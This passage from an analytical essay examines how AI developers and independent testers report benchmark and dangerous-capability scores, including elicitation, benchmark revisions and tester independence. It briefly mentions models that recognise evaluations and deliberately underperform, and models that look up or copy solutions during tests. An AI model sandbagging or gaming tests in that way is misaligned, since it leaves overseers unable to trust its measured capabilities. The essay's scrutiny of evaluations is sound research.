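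Cognition gave some notice of earlier changes to FrontierCode. In June, Cognition (2026) announced a score for Claude Sonnet 5 and added that the relative rankings "may change slightly with coming adjustments". Version 1.1 gives a zero to any run in which the model unfairly looked up a solution online. Cognition's public leaderboard now shows only version 2.0, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* still lists the earlier results separately.

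### Changes that keep the same name

ARC Prize numbers its successive ARC-AGI tests, and Cognition and Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) also make it fairly easy to see which test a score belongs to. Smaller changes are easier to miss. For example, Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. To check the effect, it recalculated GPT-5 mini's result on a public leaderboard without those 16 tasks, and the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

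Developers have left out tasks too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic later got all 500 working. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its published score of 74.9% would have been about 71.5% on the full test. Epoch AI's check suggests the real effect was much smaller, but it covered a different set of missing tasks. Even a one-point difference would have mattered in a launch table where the scores were close.

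A bigger change came on 12 February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, including the tools, test environments and limits on text, and models' scores improved significantly. It reran the most important models and left the older results off its default graph. Hiding them was sensible, because mixing old and new results would have made the upgrade look like a sudden jump in ability. But it also means a casual visitor can't see how many points came from the harness.

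OpenAI published its models' scores on both the original ExploitBench and its own harder version in the same launch post. Without a competitor's score on the harder version, readers can't tell whether rivals' scores would have fallen further.

### Timing and motives

A developer can gain from a benchmark change in three main ways. It can drop a test when a rival is ahead or its own new model is about to do badly. It can move to a new test on which its rivals have no scores. Or it can remove the tasks its own model fails. Developers can also make each of these changes for innocent reasons, since errors, leaks and saturation all get worse as models improve, and companies usually review their benchmarks before a launch.

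The timing of both SWE-bench retirements fits the suspicion that OpenAI chose the dates to avoid an awkward comparison, but that is a guess. Anthropic held the record on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI dropped it. The retraction of SWE-bench Pro came one day before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. But Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Verified was about a point, which is less than the chance variation between single runs. And an audit of benchmarks a new model is about to be tested on would naturally finish around the model's launch.

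The record on moving to tests without rivals is mixed. OpenAI first recommended a public benchmark that another company had built and anyone could run, which gave OpenAI no head start. Two months later, its launch post for GPT-5.5 also reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that the post gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test. The post also included a SWE-bench Pro score, with the footnote "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote covering both SWE-bench tests. Ganhotra complains that the companies know enough to footnote their scores but keep publishing them. A footnoted score is still better than one without a footnote, or a private score that no one can check.

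There is no sign that OpenAI removed tasks to improve its own results after either audit. The most direct way to settle whether developers drop benchmarks to look better would be to list every benchmark they have dropped from their launch posts, along with each developer's rank on it at the time. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list. If developers dropped benchmarks where they trailed much more often than benchmarks where they led, saturation and errors couldn't easily explain the difference, because those affect the leader as well.

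Ganhotra proposes the simpler rule that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include any audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI could do most of this for SWE-bench Verified by publishing the identifiers of the 82 tasks. Anyone with records of past runs could then work out how each model did on the other 418. Publishing the identifiers would leak little, because the tasks and their fixes have been public for years.

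## Tests on which a developer would prefer a low score

A developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation because a high one can cost it money. The largest companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Safeguards take time to build and block some harmless requests, and a company that hasn't finished them may have to postpone a launch.

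A developer can get a misleadingly low score without faking anything, because it is much easier to make a model do badly than well. Suppose a fault in the harness spoils 30% of first runs, and engineers who look for the fault find it four times out of five. On a coding test, they look whenever the score is disappointing, so only 6% of the final results are spoiled. On a weapons test, the low score is welcome and nobody looks, so the figure stays at 30%, even if the engineers are equally honest about both tests.

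### How weak elicitation hides an ability

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. The score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds at each hacking task one time in ten scores 10% with one attempt per task, but about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if one success in ten attempts is enough. The 65% figure better reflects the danger when an attacker can easily keep trying, and the 10% figure does when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

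Poor tools can lower scores even more on tasks with several steps that must all succeed, as many dangerous tasks have. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time completes the whole task 59% of the time. If a missing tool cuts its success on one step to 20%, it completes the task only 13% of the time, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it is bad at this kind of work.

An unsuitable harness is harder to notice on a test of dangerous capabilities than on a coding test. When gpt-oss-120b got a low coding score without its usual editing tool, the score looked suspicious because OpenAI had published a much higher one. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer's low score is often the only one available.

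So a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model has some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability with probability *s* if the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

*P*(dangerous | low score) = 0.2(1 − *s*) / [0.2(1 − *s*) + 0.8]

A low score on a thorough test with *s* = 0.9 brings the chance down from 20% to about 2%. A low score on a careless test with *s* = 0.3 brings it down only to 15%, even if the two published scores are identical. The strength of the evidence from a high score depends much less on the tester's effort, because a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, unless it copied the solution.

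### Stein-Perlman's case against the 2025 reports

In 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that the safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions. He complained partly that the reports gave too little information to interpret the scores, whether high or low. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't say what result would have shown that o3 could already do so. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

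The hacking tests had the same problem. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be sufficient. Stein-Perlman accepted, however, that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest its models weren't dangerous.

Some of the tests were also too small to rule much out. Anthropic treated a group of network-hacking challenges as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, and reported that Claude Opus 4 solved two of four, up from none for Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the four challenges were a random sample of similar ones, a model that could solve half of all such challenges would fail all four about 6% of the time. Sonnet 3.7's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't solve such challenges.

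His other complaint was that the companies' elicitation was poor, which made their models look weaker than they were. These are his clearest examples:

| Test | Lower result | Higher result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Not explained |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) | Better elicitation |
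| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 (first report) | About 0.72 (recalculated) | Several attempts counted instead of one |

RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong reference solution. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, 0.03 higher than its score for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times as large. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason for it. Until someone explains the difference, neither score is much use for judging how good Sonnet 3.6 was at AI research.

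In the Meta case, better elicitation didn't reveal a dangerous model. Stein-Perlman argued that Meta's tests couldn't support its conclusion, even though the conclusion was true.

The third row shows how much the pass rule matters. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models only one attempt at each AI research task. Stein-Perlman preferred several attempts, since a real user can often pick the best of several outputs. Allowing several attempts seems right for research code, where it is usually easy to see which version runs best.

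But companies also usually report results from a single attempt in launch posts, where they want high scores. They may have used the same method for their danger tests without considering whether it suited their purpose.

A change in how Anthropic described LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research, is harder to explain as habit. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that the test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it didn't repeat the warning and said only that the models were below the threshold, which is weak evidence of safety if the test can't rule out danger.

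Stein-Perlman called his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because the companies didn't publish enough for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how often.

### The developers' side

Companies do publish results that make their models look more dangerous. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench with its safeguards off. It also disclosed that a turn limit had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's version of the test. A company that only wanted its models to look harmless would have left the safeguards on and not mentioned the turn limit. Google DeepMind's recalculation also went against the company's apparent interest, because it made the model look almost five times as good at AI research.

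Developers can also reply that they don't wait for proof of danger. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because the model might have dangerous abilities. A threshold set well below the level of real danger can allow for a test that underestimates the model, but only if the company knows roughly how large the underestimate could be and how much harm would follow. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain" and rested partly on expert judgement. That uncertainty reflects the current state of knowledge, so any developer's claim to have set a cautious threshold is hard to check.

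Reports from 2026 cover some of what Stein-Perlman found missing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It also covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Such a model's score can be too low even when the company has tried hard to elicit its best performance.

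Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). As the title suggests, access alone doesn't guarantee useful results.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted part of the report.

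Mowshowitz calls this consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. So unlike in the RE-Bench case, the outsider did not find that the developer had understated the result. But this is a weaker test of the developers' honesty than it looks, because a company may both welcome and dislike such a finding. Fast AI-driven progress is a safety concern, but it also impresses investors.

### Google's internal index

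In its October report on Argon, Google reached a different conclusion about its own research, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved. Both findings are in the report's section on loss of control. An AI that greatly sped up the development of its successors would leave people less time to notice problems, so finding little or no acceleration is convenient for the developer.

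Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google based the finding partly on an internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

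Outsiders can't rerun this measurement without the index's tasks and weights and access to any unreleased models it covers. To check whether Google was right about why Argon did better than expected, they would also need records of how the company used its computers and staff, and a way to estimate what the same people would have achieved without AI.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to the company's faster launch schedule.

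Each statement suits its setting, since a safety report is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up research much, and an interview about the company's success is more exciting if it is. But both statements can be true. If AI doubles the amount of research a lab does while each further improvement becomes twice as hard to find, the index keeps rising at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the lab's progress without accelerating it. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over the year. Or the situation may have changed in the two months between the statements, though that is a short time.

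The statements are hardest to reconcile on the recent gains. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributed a large share of the lab's progress to help from AI. Without a published breakdown, readers can't tell whether he was describing the same data more enthusiastically or disagreeing with the report.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside index from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A steady rise in Google's index would fit that pattern. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress had accelerated by about 90% in April 2024. An index that began after that date would miss the acceleration and show only the steady, faster rate that followed.

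Outside scores are imprecise too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about 7 points wide, which equals six months of progress at the usual rate. If progress sped up by half, to 21 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after six months, which is within the margin for a single model. Google's index may be more precise. If it isn't, "no significant acceleration" could be consistent with a speed-up that would matter a good deal over several years.

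Capability scores may also fail to reflect how far companies have automated their research, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues. It proposes tracking other measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget is spent on capital. Google's figure for code changes is a partial example. Companies would have to supply most of these numbers themselves, which would raise the same question of trust unless an outsider could inspect the records.

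### Bias or imprecision?

Developers' danger scores are probably too low on average, compared with what a skilled and persistent user could get from the same models. This would be true even if the companies had no preference about the result. Ordinary measurement errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out, but elicitation errors don't. A missing tool or too few attempts can hide an ability, and hardly any mistake of this kind can create one. (Leaked answers can, which is why a surprisingly high score also deserves a second look.)

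Whether the companies' interests make the scores lower still is much less certain. It isn't enough to show that outsiders get higher scores on danger tests, because they sometimes get higher scores on tests that sell models, as the AWS team did on coding benchmarks. If *O* is the outsider's score and *D* the developer's, the effect of the company's interest is closer to:

(average *O* − *D* on danger tests) − (average *O* − *D* on tests that sell the model)

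The AWS team's results put the second average at about 1.4 points, at least for coding, but the first is unknown. Stein-Perlman's two outside comparisons show far larger gaps, 0.30 on RE-Bench's scale and 95 percentage points on Meta's hacking tests, but he chose them because they were striking. Researchers who rerun a danger test and get the same low score also have less reason to publish it. An average of the published cases would therefore exaggerate the gap, perhaps badly.

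The strongest evidence that self-interest biased the companies is in how they interpreted results. Anthropic stopped mentioning that LAB-Bench couldn't rule out danger. In the case Chan described, OpenAI chose a statistical correction that made the help GPT-4 gave with biological weapons look insignificant. Both choices made a model look safer, and neither can be explained by a faulty tool. But these are only two cases, and the companies have also made choices that made a model look less safe.

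To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to know how much effort a company puts into each kind of test. Such details are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". A company could supply much of the missing information by publishing the staff hours, attempts and computing it used for its hacking tests beside the same figures for its main coding benchmark. If it had put ten times as much effort into the coding benchmark, a low hacking score would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model.

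## Who checks developers' claims, and how independent they are

Outside testers don't sell their own models, but they need money and access to the models they test. They often get one or the other from the companies they test, or from a government with its own interest in the result. This dependence has limited what they can test, though so far it hasn't stopped them from publishing results that embarrassed a developer.

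### How outsiders test

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that anyone can buy or download. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and publishes the records, so readers can look up any answer and see how the grader marked it. (They have to solve a CAPTCHA first, which keeps out the bots that collect training data.)

Epoch AI compared eight developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own and found no significant gaps, but it had found one earlier. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI attributed it to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

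Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it tests all models under the same conditions and retries a failed request up to 30 times, so a busy server should rarely lower a score. ARC Prize relies on held-out puzzles and games, and its tests showed how far the released version of o3 fell short of the preview version.

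METR and two government bodies sometimes get access to a model before its public release, or to a version the public never sees. One of the government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The other is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. All three focus on what models could do, especially the harm they could cause, and only occasionally recheck the scores developers publish at launch.

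| Tester | Access | Money | A result from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly an ordinary customer's | Grants, donations and some commissioned work | Released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, after OpenAI had announced over 25% |
| Artificial Analysis | A customer's, sometimes before release | A private company with commercial products | Muse Wonder well behind the leading models |
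| ARC Prize | A customer's, and previews of some models | Non-profit | Released o3 well below the preview |
| METR | Before release, on terms agreed with the company | Non-profit; Anthropic paid nothing for the Mythos 5.2 assessment | A higher RE-Bench score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic's |
| AISI | Includes US models without their safeguards | UK government | Open-weight models catching up at hacking |
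| CAISI | Includes US models without their safeguards | US government | DeepSeek V4 about six months further behind than DeepSeek's figures suggested |

### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as its "most capable model to date". The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on the Intelligence Index, just behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that Chinese officials cited the model as evidence of homegrown innovation, while some Chinese developers were "far less convinced".

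A week after the launch, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), K3 scored 32.2%, and the leading US models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

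The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time would still succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests.

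The institutes' result can't show that any score Moonshot published was wrong, though some readers took it as a refutation. To replicate a score, an outsider has to give the same model the same questions, and the institutes gave K3 different ones, about a single skill. K3 could be nearly level with US models on a broad index and still be far behind them at hacking. The AWS team's rerun of the coding test DeepSWE was a replication, and K3 scored higher in it than Moonshot had published.

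The assessment does contradict the idea that K3 had caught up in general. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is more than four standard errors, even with only 41 tasks, so bad luck can't explain it. The figure for the US models also looks sound, since OpenAI later reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark.

The institutes called their results preliminary, and they could run only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), which penalises a model that needs more text to get as far. They also switched off the US models' safeguards, which were active in the versions on sale. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker choosing among public models in July might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American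 model that refused.

### DeepSeek's figures and the US centre's

CAISI (2026) reran at least one test that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported, GPQA-Diamond. In its April 2026 evaluation, it ran the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's score. CAISI did this to check its own set-up, but the match is also evidence that DeepSeek reported that score honestly.

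DeepSeek and CAISI still reached very different overall conclusions about V4. DeepSeek's published results put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the difference comes from.

| Test | Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6's lead (points) |
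|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out puzzles) | 63 | 46 | 17 |
| PortBench (held-out coding) | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46 | 32 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91 | 90 | 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95 | 96 | −1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72 | 74 | −2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94 | 96 | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 | −5 |

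Opus 4.6 leads by an average of nearly 16 points on the top three tests, none of which DeepSeek had reported. On the other six, V4 leads by an average of 0.7 points. DeepSeek couldn't have reported PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private, and CAISI also put together the hacking test, so the missing results don't show that DeepSeek hid bad scores. The mathematics tests are so close to saturation that they could hardly show a gap if there were one.

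Contamination would explain why V4 does worse on the two held-out tests, but it explains the hacking result less well, because those challenges came from a university's online training site. CAISI's harness, which gave every model the same simple agent on the hacking and coding tests, could partly explain V4's lower scores there. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, its harness and its limit on text. But the harness doesn't explain V4's lower score on the puzzles. Most likely, V4 was weaker on unfamiliar problems and the popular public tests didn't show it.

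The "eight months" also depends on how CAISI combines the tests. It borrows a formula from research on school exams, in which the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. V4 doesn't fit that assumption, since it beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics and loses badly on puzzles. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight. If those weights apply to the nine tests in the table, the three tests on which V4 does worst make up half the total (a fifth each for hacking and puzzles, and a tenth for PortBench). If each test had equal weight, those three would make up a third and V4 would look less far behind. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to make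 V4 look bad.

### Muse Wonder and a changing index

On 12 October 2026, Meta launched two models for agentic work, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* says Meta built them "to deliver state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a model that "leads" on such work.

Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder 44 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The 21-point gap is weaker evidence against Meta's claim than it looks, for three reasons.

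Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, after Meta's announcement, so Meta couldn't have been claiming to beat it. The best model on sale at the time was Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, so the relevant gap is 14 points.

The score of 44 is also from the weaker of Meta's two models. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 at launch, above GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind only Opus 5.5 (58).

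But that score came from an older version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt it on 27 October, adding two tests, upgrading three and dropping three others, including its version of OpenAI's GDPval. Astra scored 57 on the new version. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and the next one, from Google, scored 50, so Muse Wonder Full presumably scored 50 or less. If so, it went from 3 points above Astra to at least 7 below within two weeks, which could happen without either model changing. An earlier Meta model, Muse Spark, scored 52 in April and was listed at 43 in July for the same kind of reason, so index scores are hard to interpret without the version number.

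General knowledge and reasoning questions make up a quarter of the index, and they have little to do with agents. Muse Wonder did better on tests closer to Meta's claim. On AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office tasks across several business apps, it was level with Astra at about 68%, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78%. Muse Wonder Full came first on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. But in Cognition's results for FrontierCode 2.0, where agents change real software, Muse Wonder scored barely half as much as Opus 5.5. Meta's claim therefore holds for some agentic work and fails for coding. When a company calls a model "state-of-the-art" without naming a test, the claim is too vague for outsiders to refute, which benefits the company.

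### Money, access and national interest

The best-known conflict of interest among the testers involves FrontierMath, a benchmark developed by Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25%. The following month, critics objected that OpenAI had promoted its result on a test it could see and had funded without public disclosure.

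The obvious worry is that OpenAI could train on the problems. A held-out set exists to detect that, since a model that had seen the rest would do worse on the part OpenAI can't read. But small held-out sets are blunt instruments. Suppose 50 of 300 problems are held out and a model solves a quarter of each part. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 6.7 points

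OpenAI's access would have to add about 13 points before anyone could be confident it had added anything.

Epoch AI's later conduct is more reassuring than this safeguard. It published the 10% result for the released o3 four months after its funder announced the higher figure. When it corrected the benchmark in 2026, the models' ranking barely changed. The secrecy was a mistake, but it is hard to find a published result that it distorted.

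Artificial Analysis's ties to developers are less visible. Meta gave it early access to Muse Spark (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026), and it "supported Meta with pre-release evaluation" of the next version (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). In November it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind. Its cyber defence index uses some tests that partners contributed, and the launch partners include Nvidia and IBM, which also make models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It still gave Muse Wonder a score of 44, but an organisation that depends on early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

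Artificial Analysis's graders are another possible source of bias. On AA-Briefcase, its own test of office work, every AI judge comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Using three companies' models is meant to keep any one family from gaining too much, but Meta and the Chinese developers have no model on the panel. The effect on the index must be small, because Artificial Analysis converts ratings on that test with the formula (rating − 500) / 2000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. Even a large bias of 100 rating points would move the index by only 0.75 points, so it can't account for Muse Wonder's 14 points.

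METR and other organisations that test models before release depend on companies more directly. Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of testers' findings. Even without censoring a tester's conclusions, a company that dislikes them can decline to invite the tester back.

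Governments can demand more of developers, but they aren't neutral about whose models rank first. In 2025, CAISI, an office in the US Commerce Department, announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models under a heading about "shortcomings and risks" and warned that they might endanger US national security. It found that DeepSeek trailed American models on performance, cost, security and adoption. Chinese readers could reasonably wonder how CAISI would have announced the opposite result.

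Some findings in CAISI's later reports don't fit that suspicion. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. Z.ai had called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI (2026) agreed that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though only as good as an American model from about seven months earlier. Britain's AISI reported in July that open-weight models were closing the gap in hacking, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Days later, the joint assessment put K3 far behind.

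National interest probably has more influence on which questions a government asks. CAISI has published detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models, which show how far China is behind but not whether OpenAI's or Google's launch posts are accurate.

Money also limits what testers can do. On the current Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 costs $13.04 per task at its highest effort, while GPT-6.1 Terra costs $0.96. At $13.04 each, Artificial Analysis's 396 attempts at FrontierCode 2.0 would cost about $5,200 for one model at one setting. Scores also vary widely with effort. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, so a tester that can afford only one setting has to choose which one should represent the model.

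Cheap, rigid set-ups also tend to understate models' abilities. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA-Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A score below chance is plainly suspect, but a score of 60% that should be 68% is not, and usually only the model's developer has a motive to investigate it.

### Questions that leak and questions on trust

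When a test is public, anyone can check a score, but also train on the answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an old example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. Private tests avoid this, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions.

Test questions are also harder to keep private with AI models than with schoolchildren. To test a closed model, someone has to send the questions to the company's computers, where the company could keep them. If every test run carried a 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak after 30 runs would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Such a leak may do more harm than publishing the questions, because only one company gets them and nobody else knows. Open-weight models don't have this problem. For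 example, CAISI could run PortBench on DeepSeek V4 without DeepSeek seeing a task.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions private but publishing what it measures, how it works and the evidence that it measures the right thing. They model this on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner keeps questions in current use secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They also cite face-recognition tests in which the US standards agency NIST withholds the test images from the companies that enter.

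A benchmark can have an excellent published design and still contain faulty questions or a wrong answer key. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, and almost nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have found them. Rivals and customers exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro within months because they could read the tasks.

Sharing private questions with a second tester would help with both problems, and FrontierCode 2.0 shows that it can work. Cognition keeps the tasks private but let Artificial Analysis run them in its own harness. Cognition reported 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis got 46% and 42%. These results are about as close as can be expected on an agentic test, and they are better evidence of Cognition's honesty than anything it could publish alone. The arrangement also means that a test built by a company with its own coding model now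 supplies 15% of a leading independent index.

Changing the test often is another defence. Truong and colleagues describe economic models in which people who don't know exactly how a judge will weigh their work have to spread their effort instead of concentrating on one measure. Artificial Analysis creates some of that uncertainty whenever it changes its index. A company that spent September tuning a model for SciCode would have found in late October that the index no longer included it. The drawback is confusion, as with Muse Wonder Full, whose ranking fell when the test changed.

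### What the proposed remedies would fix

Standard records are the easiest remedy. If every published score had come with its prompt, temperature, harness, effort level and number of attempts, Epoch AI could have quickly found out why its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points lower than Anthropic's. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found at least one basic item missing from 96.5% of the results they checked, so standard records could fill many gaps. But they would not cover tests that a company left out of its report.

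Ganhotra proposed audit trails for benchmarks. These would let outsiders check revisions to a benchmark, but only if companies publish details such as OpenAI's list of faulty tasks.

A more ambitious idea is to have a non-profit run launch-day tests in place of developers. Companies would send it each model at least a week before release, and it would publish the results at launch. It would test the model in a standard harness and, if the company wished, in the company's own, and report both scores. Companies, governments and donors would all fund the non-profit, so that no single funder could threaten its survival, and companies would have no seats on its board.

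This would have prevented most of the confusion over ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's table compared scores from two different harnesses. It could also make in-house tests much more useful. If developers handed over their private tests, the tester could run every company's models on all of them. It would then be routine to study whether models score higher on their own developer's tests, which nobody can do now.

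In the usual form of this scheme, however, the company tells the tester which tests to run, so it can still choose those on which its model does well. DeepSeek's choice of tests made V4 look six months more advanced than it did in CAISI's evaluation. The tester should fix its list of tests in advance, as CAISI did, and publish all the results, though companies would like that much less. A week is also a short time to fit a harness to an unfamiliar model, as the AWS team's experience with Grok and Gemini shows, so the first scores might well be too low.

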